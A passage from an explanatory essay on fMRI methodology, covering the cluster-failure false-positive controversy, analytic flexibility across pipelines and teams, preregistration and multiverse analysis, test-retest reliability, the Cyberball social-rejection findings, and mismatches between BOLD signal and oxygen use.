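A bug about 15 years old contributed to the false positives, but only in AFNI's 3dClustSim. When the program smoothed its random noise, the values near the edges of the image shrank because there was nothing beyond the edge to average with. Clusters rarely formed there, so the program in effect simulated a smaller brain and set the minimum size for a significant cluster too low. The team found the bug while testing the packages, and AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015, before the first version of the paper came out. In one example, the fix raised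 the minimum size by 15%. SPM and FSL did not have the bug, but their cluster tests also gave too many false positives.

The number 40,000 came from the paper's opening summary, which originally ended by questioning "the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies", as Discover Magazine recalled two years later. That was roughly the entire fMRI literature. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), a post on his research group's blog, Nichols wrote that he regretted the number. The journal first declined to print a correction, saying that it changed an interpretation rather than a fact, but then agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

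Nichols also made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting. He started with the 40,000 papers and multiplied by a series of shares, taken from two surveys of the literature:

- 80% contained original data, which leaves 32,000.
- 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, which leaves about 18,900.
- 79% of those used cluster tests, which leaves about 14,900.
- 24% of those used a cluster-forming threshold of 0.01 or higher, which leaves about 3,600.

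The team later estimated, in *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), that about 2,500 of 23,000 papers were affected. Like the earlier estimate, this is roughly a tenth of the literature, which was less than Nichols had expected. The figure is low partly because about 13,000 of the papers in his calculation had not corrected for multiple tests at all, so they had not run the faulty test. Failing to correct at all was a worse problem, the one the dead salmon had illustrated.

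The estimate counts papers that used the setting, and some of their effects may have been strong enough to pass a better test. It also leaves out cluster tests that used a threshold of 0.001, which inflated false positives less.

### Were the analyses a fair test?

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, thought the results mostly supported the standard methods. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), they argued that cluster tests fail only with a low cluster-forming threshold, and that the theory had always required a high one. They repeated the two-group comparison on the Beijing scans with a threshold of 0.001 and got acceptable error rates. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that a cluster with more than one peak is a sign that the threshold is too low.

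The weakness was already known. In 2014, Woo's team had recommended a cluster-forming threshold of p < 0.001 as the most lenient default. But FSL's default was 0.01, and about a quarter of the cluster tests in the survey used that threshold or a more lenient one. Many researchers evidently didn't know that the tests required a strict threshold, or didn't think it mattered.

Their good result also depended on voxel size, which Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) examined in a commentary on *Cluster failure*. When software aligns a brain to the template, it also converts the image to a new voxel size, which researchers can set. Flandin and Friston had used voxels 3 millimetres wide, close to the original scans, while Eklund's team had used the 2-millimetre default of SPM and FSL. Mueller's group took 47 resting scans, added an imaginary task and converted them to several voxel sizes. In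 all 47 people, smaller voxels gave smaller corrected p values. On average the p values fell to less than half their original size. Converting an image to smaller voxels adds no information, but a researcher could get a significant result just by changing this setting.

In *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), Robert Cox and other AFNI developers wrote that Eklund's team had concentrated on the highest error rates, which made the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". This is a fair criticism of the 70% figure, which came from the worst combination of settings, but a less convincing defence of the 0.01 threshold, where rates of around 50% were common. Cox's group nevertheless added an option to AFNI's simulation that allows for the long tail, and the package now includes a permutation test.

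The psychologist Scott Slotnick objected to the use of resting scans because people daydream at rest, and a set of brain regions called the default network is active when they do. This would be a serious problem if the activity happened to follow the timing of the imaginary task. But it can't easily explain why the cluster tests also gave too many false positives in comparisons between two random groups, since any activity the groups share cancels out.

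Critics also objected to the imaginary tasks. Slotnick called the short-event designs unrealistic because they had only one kind of event, and others thought the rests between events were too short. Flandin and Friston pointed out that everyone in a group had the same timing, so a drift at the same moment in every scan could look like a response. The 2018 reanalysis added two designs to address these criticisms. Both compared two imaginary tasks, with rests of 11 to 13 seconds in the Beijing version, and one gave every person a different random order and timing. The error rates did not fall and were, if anything, higher with individual timings.

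### Where permutation failed

Flandin and Friston had also noticed that the permutation test itself gave too many false positives in some analyses of a single group. They took this to mean that the scans contained a signal that really did follow the imaginary task. The 2018 reanalysis found that they were largely right, although the signal was not caused by thinking.

The Oulu scans gave the most false positives. Eklund and colleagues found many of the false clusters near the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the top of the brain. Pulse and breathing probably changed the signal there, and in several people this happened to match the random task. If many people have a false response in the same place, a test on one group will detect it as a shared response, but it cancels out in a comparison of two groups. The Oulu voxels were also two to two and a half times the volume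 of the others, which probably made them more sensitive to this sort of noise.

The team tried several remedies, including 24 measures of head movement instead of the usual six, and a method that gives less weight to people with unusual results. None worked for every site. They then cleaned the scans with ICA FIX, a program that splits a scan into separate patterns and removes those that a trained classifier labels as noise. For the Cambridge scans, the error rate fell to 5% when they combined this cleaning with a two-sided test, which looks for decreases as well as increases. For the Oulu scans, they also had to label patterns from ten people by hand and retrain the classifier on them.

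Even with cleaned data, FSL's standard cluster test gave too many false positives, and using a two-sided test made the problem worse. A two-sided test at 5% is two one-sided tests at 2.5% each, so the team checked how the number of false positives changed at stricter levels. A sound test should give half as many at 2.5% as at 5%, and a fifth as many at 1%. FSL's test gave 88% as many at 2.5% as at 5%, and 69% as many at 1%. The random-field p values were therefore least accurate for the results that looked strongest.

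## How much do results depend on who analyses the data?

The software package and the cluster threshold are only two of the choices behind a brain map. Researchers also decide how much to smooth the images, which variables to include in the model, and how to correct for head movement and for the number of tests. Most of these steps have several options that an expert reviewer would accept. This range of acceptable choices, which can lead to different results from the same data, is called analytic flexibility.

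Laboratories design and analyse fMRI studies in very different ways. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, cites his own survey of 241 published fMRI studies, which used 207 different combinations of design and analysis steps. The width of the blur used for smoothing ranged from 3 to 12 millimetres. Updating the software can also change results. *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results* cites a study of brain anatomy in which a new version of the same program changed some measurements by more than 10%.

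### Thousands of pipelines for one experiment

A pipeline is the complete sequence of analysis steps from the raw scans to the map. To see how much the choice of pipeline matters, Carp reanalysed a published experiment in which people responded to a signal but sometimes had to hold back at the last moment. He compared successful stops with ordinary responses in data from 13 people.

Joshua Carp listed ten steps in fMRI analysis, with two to four options for each. For example, the blur width could be 4, 8 or 12 millimetres, and the model could have 0, 6, 12 or 24 columns for head movement. The combinations made 6,912 pipelines. He then applied five corrections for multiple tests to each result, which gave 34,560 maps.

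The most active voxel in the left half of the brain turned up in 672 different places, depending on the pipeline, and the one in the right half in 534. These peaks lay in 69 of the 128 regions of a standard brain atlas. The share of the brain that was significant ranged from none to 26.3%, and much of that depended on the correction:

| Correction | Median share of brain voxels that were significant |
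| --- | --- |
| Cluster size from simulated noise, first cut-off 0.01 | 12.8% |
| Cluster size from simulated noise, first cut-off 0.001 | 5.4% |
| Cluster size from simulated noise, first cut-off 0.0001 | 1.9% |
| False discovery rate of 0.05 | 10.8% |
| Random field theory, voxel test | 0.16% |

About 90% of the voxels in the brain were significant in at least one map, and none was significant in every map. Carp concluded that a persistent enough researcher could probably find activation in almost any region, and that a researcher who hoped to find none could do so too.

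Some results were stable. One voxel in the right superior temporal gyrus was significant in 93% of the maps. In the right inferior frontal gyrus, a region that other research links to stopping an action, the most consistent voxel was significant in 77%. Most pipelines showed a response in this region, but its strength and exact location varied. Carp thought his results largely upheld the original study's conclusions. The sample was small, but at 13 people it was close to the median of about 15 for single-group studies at the time.

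Flexibility leads to extra false positives only if researchers report some of their analyses and leave out others. Suppose a region has no real response, and a researcher tries five pipelines that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is about 23% if the five results are unrelated, and 5% if they always agree. With real pipelines the chance is in between, because they share the same data. Carp knew of no evidence that fMRI researchers reported selectively, although researchers in other fields had done so. He pointed out that selective reporting needn't be deliberate. Someone whose result contradicts earlier studies may keep adjusting the analysis until the result looks right.

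### Seventy teams and nine hypotheses

Carp built all his pipelines himself, so they may not resemble what laboratories do. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept or reject a series of gambles. Every team tested the same nine hypotheses, each linking activity in a brain region to a feature of the task, such as the size of the possible gain. The teams had up to 100 days to analyse the scans as they normally would and report, yes or no, whether the data supported each hypothesis.

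No two teams used the same pipeline. On one hypothesis 84% of them answered yes, on three others about 6% did, and on the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%. Two teams picked at random would give opposite answers to a given hypothesis nearly 30% of the time, and about 40% of the time for the five with the most disagreement.

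The organisers looked for features of the analysis that predicted whether a team would answer yes. The strongest predictor was the smoothness of the team's final map, and teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer yes. The amount of smoothing that teams chose to apply did not predict the answer by itself, so the extra smoothness that mattered probably came from other steps, such as the handling of head movement.

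Teams that used FSL were more likely to answer yes than teams that used SPM, with an odds ratio of 6.69. Taken at face value, that would raise a 20% chance of a yes to about 63%. Teams that used formula-based corrections also answered yes more often than teams that used methods such as permutation tests, as the problems with cluster thresholds would suggest. But only the effect of image smoothness held up consistently when the organisers checked the results with a second method, and each of these factors accounted for only a few percent of the variation.

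They also ran two prediction markets, in which researchers could earn money by forecasting the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The actual share averaged about 28% over the nine hypotheses. Researchers who had not taken part in the analysis predicted 69% on average, and team members predicted 60%. Team members ranked the hypotheses in nearly the right order, but they knew their own team's results and tended to trade in line with them.

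### Similar maps, opposite answers

Among the voxels that at least one team found active, the typical overlap between two teams' thresholded maps was 0 to 6%, depending on the hypothesis. For every hypothesis, some teams found no active voxels and others found tens of thousands.

The maps before thresholding were more alike. For each hypothesis, most teams belonged to one large group. The average correlation between two teams' maps in that group ranged from 0.44 to 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. Teams with similar maps still gave different answers. In the largest group for the first hypothesis, 38% answered yes.

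A good part of the teams' disagreement arose before they applied thresholds and drew the borders of brain regions. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one set of borders to every team's unthresholded maps, and the answers varied about as much as before. A small difference between two maps can put a region above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

The organisers then combined the unthresholded maps in a single analysis that accounted for their all coming from the same participants. It supported four of the hypotheses, including three on which most teams had answered no. If the combined analysis is right, the majority missed real effects on those three hypotheses, and the minority who disagreed had found them.

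Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues expected similar variability in other fields with very large datasets and complicated analyses. Interpretability is plausibly one of these fields, since the circuit that researchers find in a neural network can change with the settings they choose.

### Does preregistration help?

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. That stops them from choosing the pipeline that gives the best result, as long as the plan is detailed and they follow it. In a registered report, which is stricter, a journal reviews the plan in advance and agrees to publish the results whatever they are.

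Few brain researchers preregister their studies. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) reviewed 515 studies that linked differences between people, such as personality or symptoms, to measures of the brain. About two thirds used MRI. Only 26 (5%) mentioned a preregistration, and 15 of those were registered after data collection had begun.

Of the 26 preregistered studies, 81% reported at least one significant association, compared with 97% of the others. This gap is consistent with preregistration limiting selective reporting, but the sample is small, and researchers who preregister may be more careful in other ways. For instance, they were much more likely to have calculated their statistical power. Only 12 of the 26 studies (46%) found a significant effect that they had predicted in their plan.

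Evidence from psychology is less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, and the preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results.

Researchers also depart from their preregistered plans. Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined studies that record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp in *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, 92 of the preregistered studies they found had led to published papers, and only 15 of those papers fully followed their plans. Clayson thought the cause was mostly lack of time, not dishonesty.

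Some preregistered plans also leave out the steps where researchers have the most choice. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* reviewed studies of an electrical brain signal that follows mistakes, and found that 3% of those from 2020 and 15% of those from 2025 had preregistered at least some of their data cleaning.

Cleaning brain data is hard to plan because the right choice may depend on problems nobody foresaw. Wacker and colleagues recommend blind analysis, in which researchers choose every step of the analysis while the results that matter are hidden from them. None of the 515 studies reported using it.

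Preregistration would not have made the 70 teams agree, because each team could have registered its usual pipeline, followed it exactly and still reached a different answer from the others. Preregistration removes the bias from picking a favourable analysis, but it doesn't show whether another reasonable analysis would have given the same result.

### Running many pipelines

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run many defensible pipelines on the same data and report all the results, which shows how much the findings depend on the choice of pipeline. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues considered this the most important remedy. It used to take a lot of effort, but AI programs that write and run code can now reduce that work.

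*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform on which AI agents analyse brain scans and keep a record of every run. In one collaboration, the researchers expanded a standard analysis into 480 versions, which differed in how they measured the connections between brain regions, removed unwanted signals and classified the results. One of the collaborators' hypotheses held only with certain estimation methods, so the researchers concluded that the effect was not generally robust. A single pipeline could not have shown this, but the evidence comes from the platform's own developers, who checked the hypotheses only after the analysis was complete. The same tools would also make it much easier to run 480 analyses and publish only the best one.

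Researchers who run many pipelines still have to decide what would count as support for a hypothesis. *A sensitivity analysis of preprocessing pipelines* (Ozenne, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2025) develops tests of two null hypotheses for PET data. The first is that there is no effect in any pipeline, and rejecting it means that the effect exists in at least one. The second is that at least one pipeline has no effect. Rejecting it means that the effect exists in all of them, which is much harder to show.

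### Combining the maps

Another option is to merge the results into one map. Stouffer's method, the usual way to pool separate studies, uses Z scores, which are t values converted to a common scale where pure noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It averages the Z scores from K studies and multiplies the average by √K, because agreement between independent studies is strong evidence.

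Pipelines that analyse the same scans are not independent. Suppose 20 pipelines each give a Z score of 1 at some voxel, which is weak evidence. Stouffer's method gives 1 × √20, or about 4.5, which looks overwhelming. If the pipelines' results have a correlation of ρ with one another, the correct formula is

combined Z = average Z / √((1 + (K − 1) × ρ) / K)

With a correlation of 0.8, the denominator is √(16.2/20), or 0.9, and the combined Z score is only 1.1.

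Lefort-Besnard, Nichols and Maumet tested this correction on simulated noise in *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* (2025). Stouffer's method gave far too many false positives when the pipelines were correlated, while the corrected average kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%.

Lefort-Besnard and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version that gives less weight to pipelines that largely duplicate others. In theory it is the most powerful method, and it worked well on the simulated data and on 24 similar pipelines from one laboratory. On maps from 55 of the 70 teams, however, it marked 48% of the voxels as significant for the first hypothesis at an uncorrected cut-off of 0.05, compared with 9% for the corrected average. It had given extra weight to the teams whose maps differed most from the rest, including some that showed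 the opposite pattern. The researchers therefore recommend the corrected average as the default.

All these methods assume that every pipeline is valid, so a mistake that most teams share will remain in the average. Combining pipelines also can't correct for an unusual sample, because every map comes from the same volunteers.

### Did the teams answer the same question?

Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the analyses tested different things. Carp's pipelines modelled the blood response in three ways. One tested whether the standard delayed curve was larger during stopping, and another tested whether the response differed in any way over time between stopping and responding. A voxel can pass one test and fail the other without either test being wrong. Of his five corrections, the random field method controls the familywise error rate and another controls the false discovery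 rate, so the two should not give the same map.

In the 70-team study, seven teams had maps for the first hypothesis that were roughly the reverse of everyone else's. Four of them had used models that did not properly separate the response to the size of the gain from the response to doing the task at all. Those teams had been asked about gains, so this was an error. Two others had included extra columns that overlapped with the one for gains, which changed the meaning of the result. That is closer to a valid answer to a different question. (The details of the seventh team's model were not available.)

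*The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, raises a related objection, that the yes-or-no format caused some of the divergence. This is fair, since the underlying maps agreed better than the answers did. But published papers also usually report regions as either active or not, so their readers face the same problem.

Different questions can't explain most of the disagreement, because the large group of teams with similar maps still split on the first hypothesis, and using the same threshold and regions for every team did not reduce the disagreement much. For multiverse analyses, *Multicurious* (2026), a guide for several disciplines, advises researchers to judge whether each option is defensible and whether the options are equivalent before running the analyses. Two careful researchers could judge differently and draw up different lists of pipelines for the same data, and one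 might find an effect robust where the other did not.

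## Which fMRI findings and practices survived?

Nobody has repeated every fMRI study, so the share of findings that were right is unknown. But findings about the brain's average response to a strong contrast between conditions have mostly held up, as have some claims that particular regions are specialised. Claims about differences between individuals have held up much less well.

### Average responses

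In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) analysed 11 common tasks from two projects that had scanned some people twice. Each task is meant to activate a target region. For example, the amygdala is usually more active when people look at emotional faces than when they look at shapes, and the ventral striatum is usually more active when they win money than when they lose it. All 11 tasks activated their target regions in the group average, although one project had rescanned only 45 people and the other 20.

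Chaarani and colleagues (2021) found that the active regions in much larger samples matched those in earlier studies. They published average maps for American children aged nine and ten, with roughly 5,500 to 6,700 children in each of three tasks. They also compared the maps of separate groups of children, which is a better check than counting significant voxels, because in a sample of thousands even a tiny response is significant.

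These tasks are a favourable sample, since researchers had developed them to produce a strong response in a chosen region. Their success is weak evidence about subtler contrasts, such as those between two kinds of moral dilemma, and it does not justify reverse inference, such as taking an active amygdala as a sign of anxiety.

### The face area

The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain towards the back, is probably the best-supported specialised region that fMRI has found. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described it in 1997. In 12 of 15 people, they found a spot that responded more to faces than to everyday objects. They then ran new tests on each person's spot, using houses, hands and scrambled faces, and it responded more strongly to faces each time. These tests used separate data from the scans that located the spot, so the result did not depend on circular analysis.

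Electrode studies, which don't rely on blood oxygen, supported the fMRI finding that some brain regions are face-selective. In 2006 Doris Tsao and colleagues used fMRI to find a face-selective patch in macaque monkeys, then recorded from single cells inside it. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% strongly preferred faces. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues studied a patient who had electrodes on the surface of his brain for medical reasons. fMRI and the electrodes identified the same two face-selective spots. When the team passed a current through those electrodes, the faces of people in front of him appeared to warp. This result comes from only one patient, but it is evidence that the region contributes to seeing faces and does not merely become active at the same time.

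Researchers still disagree about what the fusiform face area is for. Isabel Gauthier and others have argued that it handles any category of similar things that a person is expert at telling apart, such as birds for a birdwatcher. Both sides accept that it responds to faces.

### Differences between people

A measure can only explain how people differ if it gives the same person roughly the same score twice. Researchers usually check this for fMRI with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). For two scans it is

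ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

B is large when people's average scores are far apart, and E is large when people's scores shift relative to one another between scans. An ICC of 1 means the differences between people repeat perfectly. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor and an ICC of at least 0.6 is good.

A region can respond very reliably on average and still have a poor ICC. Here are invented contrasts for four people:

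| Person | First scan | Second scan | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The group average is 5 in both scans and differs from zero with p < 0.01 in each, even with only four people. B is 1.67 and E is 1, so the ICC is 0.67/2.67, or 0.25. Either scan would be enough to show that this region responds to the task, but a researcher who wanted to know whether person 1 responds less than person 2 would get opposite answers from the two scans.

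Elliott and colleagues pooled 90 small test-retest experiments from 56 articles, with about 1,000 participants. The average ICC was 0.397 where articles reported every ICC they had calculated, but 0.705 in the 13 experiments where they reported only ICCs above some cut-off. Those 13 experiments were meant to check whether fMRI is reliable, but their reported results had the same selection problem that was at issue in the "voodoo correlations" dispute.

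In the 11 tasks the team analysed itself, the ICCs of the target regions ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. Regions that a task was designed to activate were not significantly more reliable than other regions. Anatomical measurements from the same people, such as cortical thickness, mostly had ICCs above 0.8, so the scanners did not cause the low reliability.

The team's explanation is that researchers designed these tasks to produce the same response in everyone, which makes them poor tools for studying differences between people. The Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, has the same problem even when used without a scanner. Nearly everyone is slower when the word and the ink conflict, but measurements of each person's delay have a reliability of only about 0.45.

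These figures also suggest that Vul's group set the reliability ceiling too high. The group had assumed a reliability of 0.7 for fMRI, and Lieberman's group replied that the true value might be 0.9. With a reliability of 0.397 for fMRI and the same 0.8 for the questionnaire, a perfect relationship would on average appear as a correlation of √(0.8 × 0.397), or about 0.56. The comparison is imperfect, because people themselves can change in the weeks or months between scans.

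Low reliability also means a study needs more people. Elliott and colleagues calculated that, with an ICC of 0.397, a study would need more than 214 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and more than 2,000 for a true correlation of 0.1. They put the median sample size of fMRI studies at 28.5. For the same reason, brain-wide association studies, which search the whole brain for links to traits such as intelligence, typically need thousands of participants, although Bandettini (2022) thought that better signal and more careful measurement of the traits would help.

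Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) thought this picture was too bleak, and argued in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* that reliability depends on what the researcher measures. The average signal in one region is a crude measure, but a statistical model can combine the pattern across many voxels into one score. According to the summary of an earlier version, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, such scores had ICCs above 0.75 in eight studies of pain and in a study of more than 300 people who looked at emotional pictures. These were short-term retests, so the scores may not repeat after four months. According to the same summary, some uses don't require stable differences between people.

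The two positions are fairly close. Elliott and colleagues had also recommended models of this kind and warned against giving all of fMRI a single reliability figure. Holiga, Sambataro and colleagues (2018), in *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence*, had found that reliability varied widely among eight common tasks in 30 people. Reliability also depends on the contrast. In *The YOUth cohort study*, comparing faces with houses gave a more reliable response than comparing faces with rest. But the traditional measure, one number per person from one region, has the weakest record, and the early personality studies relied on it.

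### Social rejection, twenty years on

The 2003 study of social rejection reported that the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate cortex responds on average when people are left out, and that people who felt more distress had a stronger response there. It also interpreted the response as a kind of pain, because physical pain activates the same area.

The participants played Cyberball, a computer game in which three players throw a ball to one another. The program really controls the other two players, and at some point they stop throwing to the participant. Many laboratories have since used the same game in the scanner, which gives an unusually direct record of whether the finding held up.

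*Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion* (Labek and Viviani, 2024) summarises four meta-analyses of these studies. Two of them, by Cacioppo's and Vijayakumar's groups, found significant activity lower down, in the ventral anterior cingulate, and in parts of the frontal lobe, but not in the dorsal region. Rotge's group found both the dorsal and the ventral parts active, which partly supports the original claim. But the link with distress was strongest in ventral areas, not in the dorsal region as first claimed.

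The largest of the four is Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021), *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, with 53 studies and 1,817 participants. It tested whether the peaks of activity that different studies reported were closer together than expected by chance. The ventral anterior cingulate and the posterior cingulate passed, but the dorsal region did not. At most seven of the studies (fewer than 15%) had reported a peak there. A method based on reported peaks can miss a weak response, because a study with 34 people (the average here) often won't detect one. So the meta-analysis can't rule out a small dorsal response, but it does rule out the strong and consistent one that seemed likely from the 2003 paper.

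Labek and Viviani then scanned 26 people. They measured blood flow directly with arterial spin labelling, which magnetically tags blood before it enters the brain and suits long-lasting states better than BOLD does. They found more activity during exclusion than during play in the ventral anterior cingulate and the inferior frontal gyrus, but no such increase in the dorsal region, even without correction. The sample was small, and its estimated power ranged from 20% to nearly 100% across the brain, so the missing dorsal response would mean little without the meta-analyses.

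They also questioned the control task. The 2003 study had compared exclusion with playing, but players also have to decide where to throw and press a button. People who only watch the others play do the same thing as excluded people, except that nobody is leaving them out. When Labek and Viviani compared watching with playing, the ventral anterior cingulate was significantly more active during watching too. Exclusion differed from watching in that region and the inferior frontal gyrus only when they limited the search to those two regions, with p values of about 0.03. Neither would pass the Bonferroni threshold for two regions, 0.025. A study of teenagers, *Neural signatures of bullying experience and social rejection in teenagers*, also found that the ventral response was less distinctive when the comparison was with passive viewing.

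The interpretation as pain has also held up poorly. Being left out of a game is surprising as well as unpleasant, and the dorsal anterior cingulate also responds to violated expectations that don't involve other people. In *Is dorsal anterior cingulate cortex activation in response to social exclusion due to expectancy violation?*, Kawamoto, Onoda and colleagues (2012) tried to separate surprise from unpleasantness by adding a condition in which the participant unexpectedly received too many throws. By 2016, according to *Target and Non-Target Processing during Oddball and Cyberball*, critics were arguing that the overlap with physical pain did not show that exclusion and physical pain feel alike, or that the shared regions are specific to pain.

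### How to read an old study

Few findings have a record like this one, so a reader usually has only the original paper. In their 2018 reanalysis of the cluster tests, Eklund and colleagues suggested thinking about an uncorrected study, or one of the roughly 2,500 that used the worst cluster setting, in terms of four possible situations:

| Name | Is the effect real in the population studied? | What would happen next? |
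| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust true positive | Yes | It stays significant with better methods |
| Fragile true positive | Yes | It loses significance with better methods |
| False positive | No | It doesn't hold up |
| Idiosyncratic false positive | No | Later studies find it in other populations |

A fragile true positive is easy to mistake for a false positive because both can disappear on reanalysis. A false positive can also be idiosyncratic, for example if a study of students reports, by luck, a response that occurs in older people but not in students.

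Nobody can observe which situation applies. Even the first two usually can't be told apart, because most laboratories did not archive their scans for reanalysis. The team's rule of thumb was therefore to be most sceptical of results with no correction at all, followed by cluster results that used the lenient threshold of 0.01 and only just passed. Large clusters with p values far below 0.05 may well survive, but a cluster with a p value of 0.018 did not survive the 2016 reanalysis.

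By these rules, the dorsal cingulate finding belongs in the most doubtful group, because the 2003 study used the ten-voxel rule that Vul's group criticised. The later studies make a robust effect very unlikely, but a fragile one is still possible given Rotge's meta-analysis.

The scheme assumes that an effect is either present or absent, although Taylor and colleagues doubt that any response in grey matter is exactly zero. Even if they are right, the rules of thumb still work, because a tiny effect that passes the cut-off by luck tends to have a p value close to it.

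### Did researchers change what they do?

On the criticism that the dead salmon made famous, they did. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, read 388 papers from 2017 on task-based fMRI, and 371 of them (95.6%) reported corrected statistics for their main results. Earlier surveys had found many more uncorrected papers:

| Papers published in | Papers surveyed | Share without formal correction |
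| --- | --- | --- |
| 2007–2012 | 241 | 41% |
| 2008 | 490 | 29% |
| 2010–2011 | 100 | 19% |
| 2010–2011 | 814 | 6% |
| 2017 | 388 | 4.4% |

Two surveys of the same years gave 19% and 6%, so the figure depends heavily on which papers are included. The 6% comes from seven leading journals. The fairest comparison is probably between the first and last rows, because Yeung searched for papers in much the same way as Carp had for the earlier survey. Between those two surveys, the figure fell from 41% to 4.4%.

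Researchers barely changed their cluster thresholds. Of the 270 papers that used cluster tests, 128 (47%) set the cluster-forming threshold at 0.001 or stricter, as Woo's team and others had recommended. The share was 71% for SPM studies, 38% for AFNI and 23% for FSL, whose default was still 0.01. Another 72 papers (27%) used 0.01 or something more lenient, compared with about a quarter in Woo's survey of papers from 2010 and 2011. Only six of the 270 used a permutation test. Yeung collected the papers in July 2017, a year after *Cluster failure* appeared, so many of the researchers had presumably analysed their data before it came out.

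The median sample was 33 people, only slightly more than the 28.5 in an automated count of papers from 2015. More than a third of the studies had 25 people or fewer, and the largest had 1,299. A sample of 33 can be enough to measure an average response to a strong contrast, but by Elliott and colleagues' calculation it is far too small to measure a correlation with personality.

Newer surveys cover only parts of the field. A later count by the same author included only papers citing Lieberman and Cunningham, and the 2026 review by Wacker and colleagues, which found preregistration in 5% of studies, included only research on individual differences. The field was much quicker to adopt the reform that software could automate than those that required more volunteers or a plan written in advance. Software defaults were the other obstacle, since researchers who accepted FSL's standard settings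 at the time got a corrected map with too lenient a threshold. FSL has since tightened its default to about p = 0.001.

### What better statistics could not fix

All the corrections concern whether the BOLD signal really changed. A perfectly corrected map can still mislead if changes in the signal don't match changes in brain activity, and some recent measurements suggest that they often don't.

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people while they solved number puzzles or did a simple control task with letters. They measured blood flow and the share of oxygen that tissue takes from the blood, as well as the BOLD signal. Multiplying the first two by the oxygen content of arterial blood gives the tissue's oxygen use, a more direct sign than BOLD of how hard nerve cells are working. Oxygen use moved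 in the opposite direction to BOLD in about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change (31% where the BOLD signal rose and 66% where it fell).

This is possible because blood flow and oxygen use push the BOLD signal in opposite directions. An equation from the 1990s, the Davis model, describes the balance:

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α − β) × O^β]

F is blood flow during the task divided by flow at baseline, and O is the same ratio for oxygen use. M is the largest possible BOLD change. Epp and colleagues took the values M = 5.5%, α = 0.23 and β = 1.3 from recent studies. With these values, if a task raises oxygen use by 23% and blood flow by 46%, the BOLD signal rises by about 0.7%. If flow rises by only 5% with the same increase in oxygen use, the signal falls by about 1.3%, even though the tissue is working equally hard.

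The standard account, in which blood flow rises about twice as much as oxygen use, held on average where the BOLD signal rose, with flow up 6.5% and oxygen use up 3.1%. It fit less well where the signal fell. Flow and oxygen use hardly changed on average in those regions, and none of the nine clusters showed a significant fall in oxygen use. Two clusters, in areas involved in hearing, showed a significant rise in oxygen use, though the team did not correct the cluster tests for multiple comparisons.

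The 31% mismatch for increases is probably too high. Each voxel's oxygen figure combines several noisy measurements, and where the true change is small, noise will often give it the wrong sign. When the team kept only voxels with clear changes in flow or oxygen use and excluded those dominated by large blood vessels, the mismatch fell to 11% to 29% for increases but stayed high for decreases, at 68% to 78%. In a second study of ten people, which used the same voxel size for the different measurements, 40% of voxels again showed a mismatch.

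Other work also casts doubt on whether a fall in the BOLD signal means less brain activity. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) measured glucose, the brain's main fuel, while people did a card-sorting task. Glucose use rose in the posterior cingulate, where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell. But *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026) cites substantial evidence from electrode recordings that a falling signal goes with inhibition, in which nerve cells suppress one another's firing, and some evidence that it can come from large increases in activity. The cause may differ between brain regions, so a researcher who finds a region "deactivated" can't conclude that it was less active.

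Koc and colleagues report that the BOLD signal follows the electrical activity linked to a region's input and local processing more closely than the firing that sends the region's output elsewhere. In some experiments, the BOLD signal did not change when the firing stopped. So even a genuine increase in the signal may come from a region that is receiving a lot of information and passing little of it on.

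Epp and colleagues recommend measuring oxygen use directly in future studies, especially studies of older people and patients whose blood vessels respond differently. Their method requires an injected contrast agent, and each condition has to last about six minutes instead of the usual 30 seconds, so most laboratories are unlikely to adopt it for routine work.

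## Do interpretability tools find structure in untrained networks?

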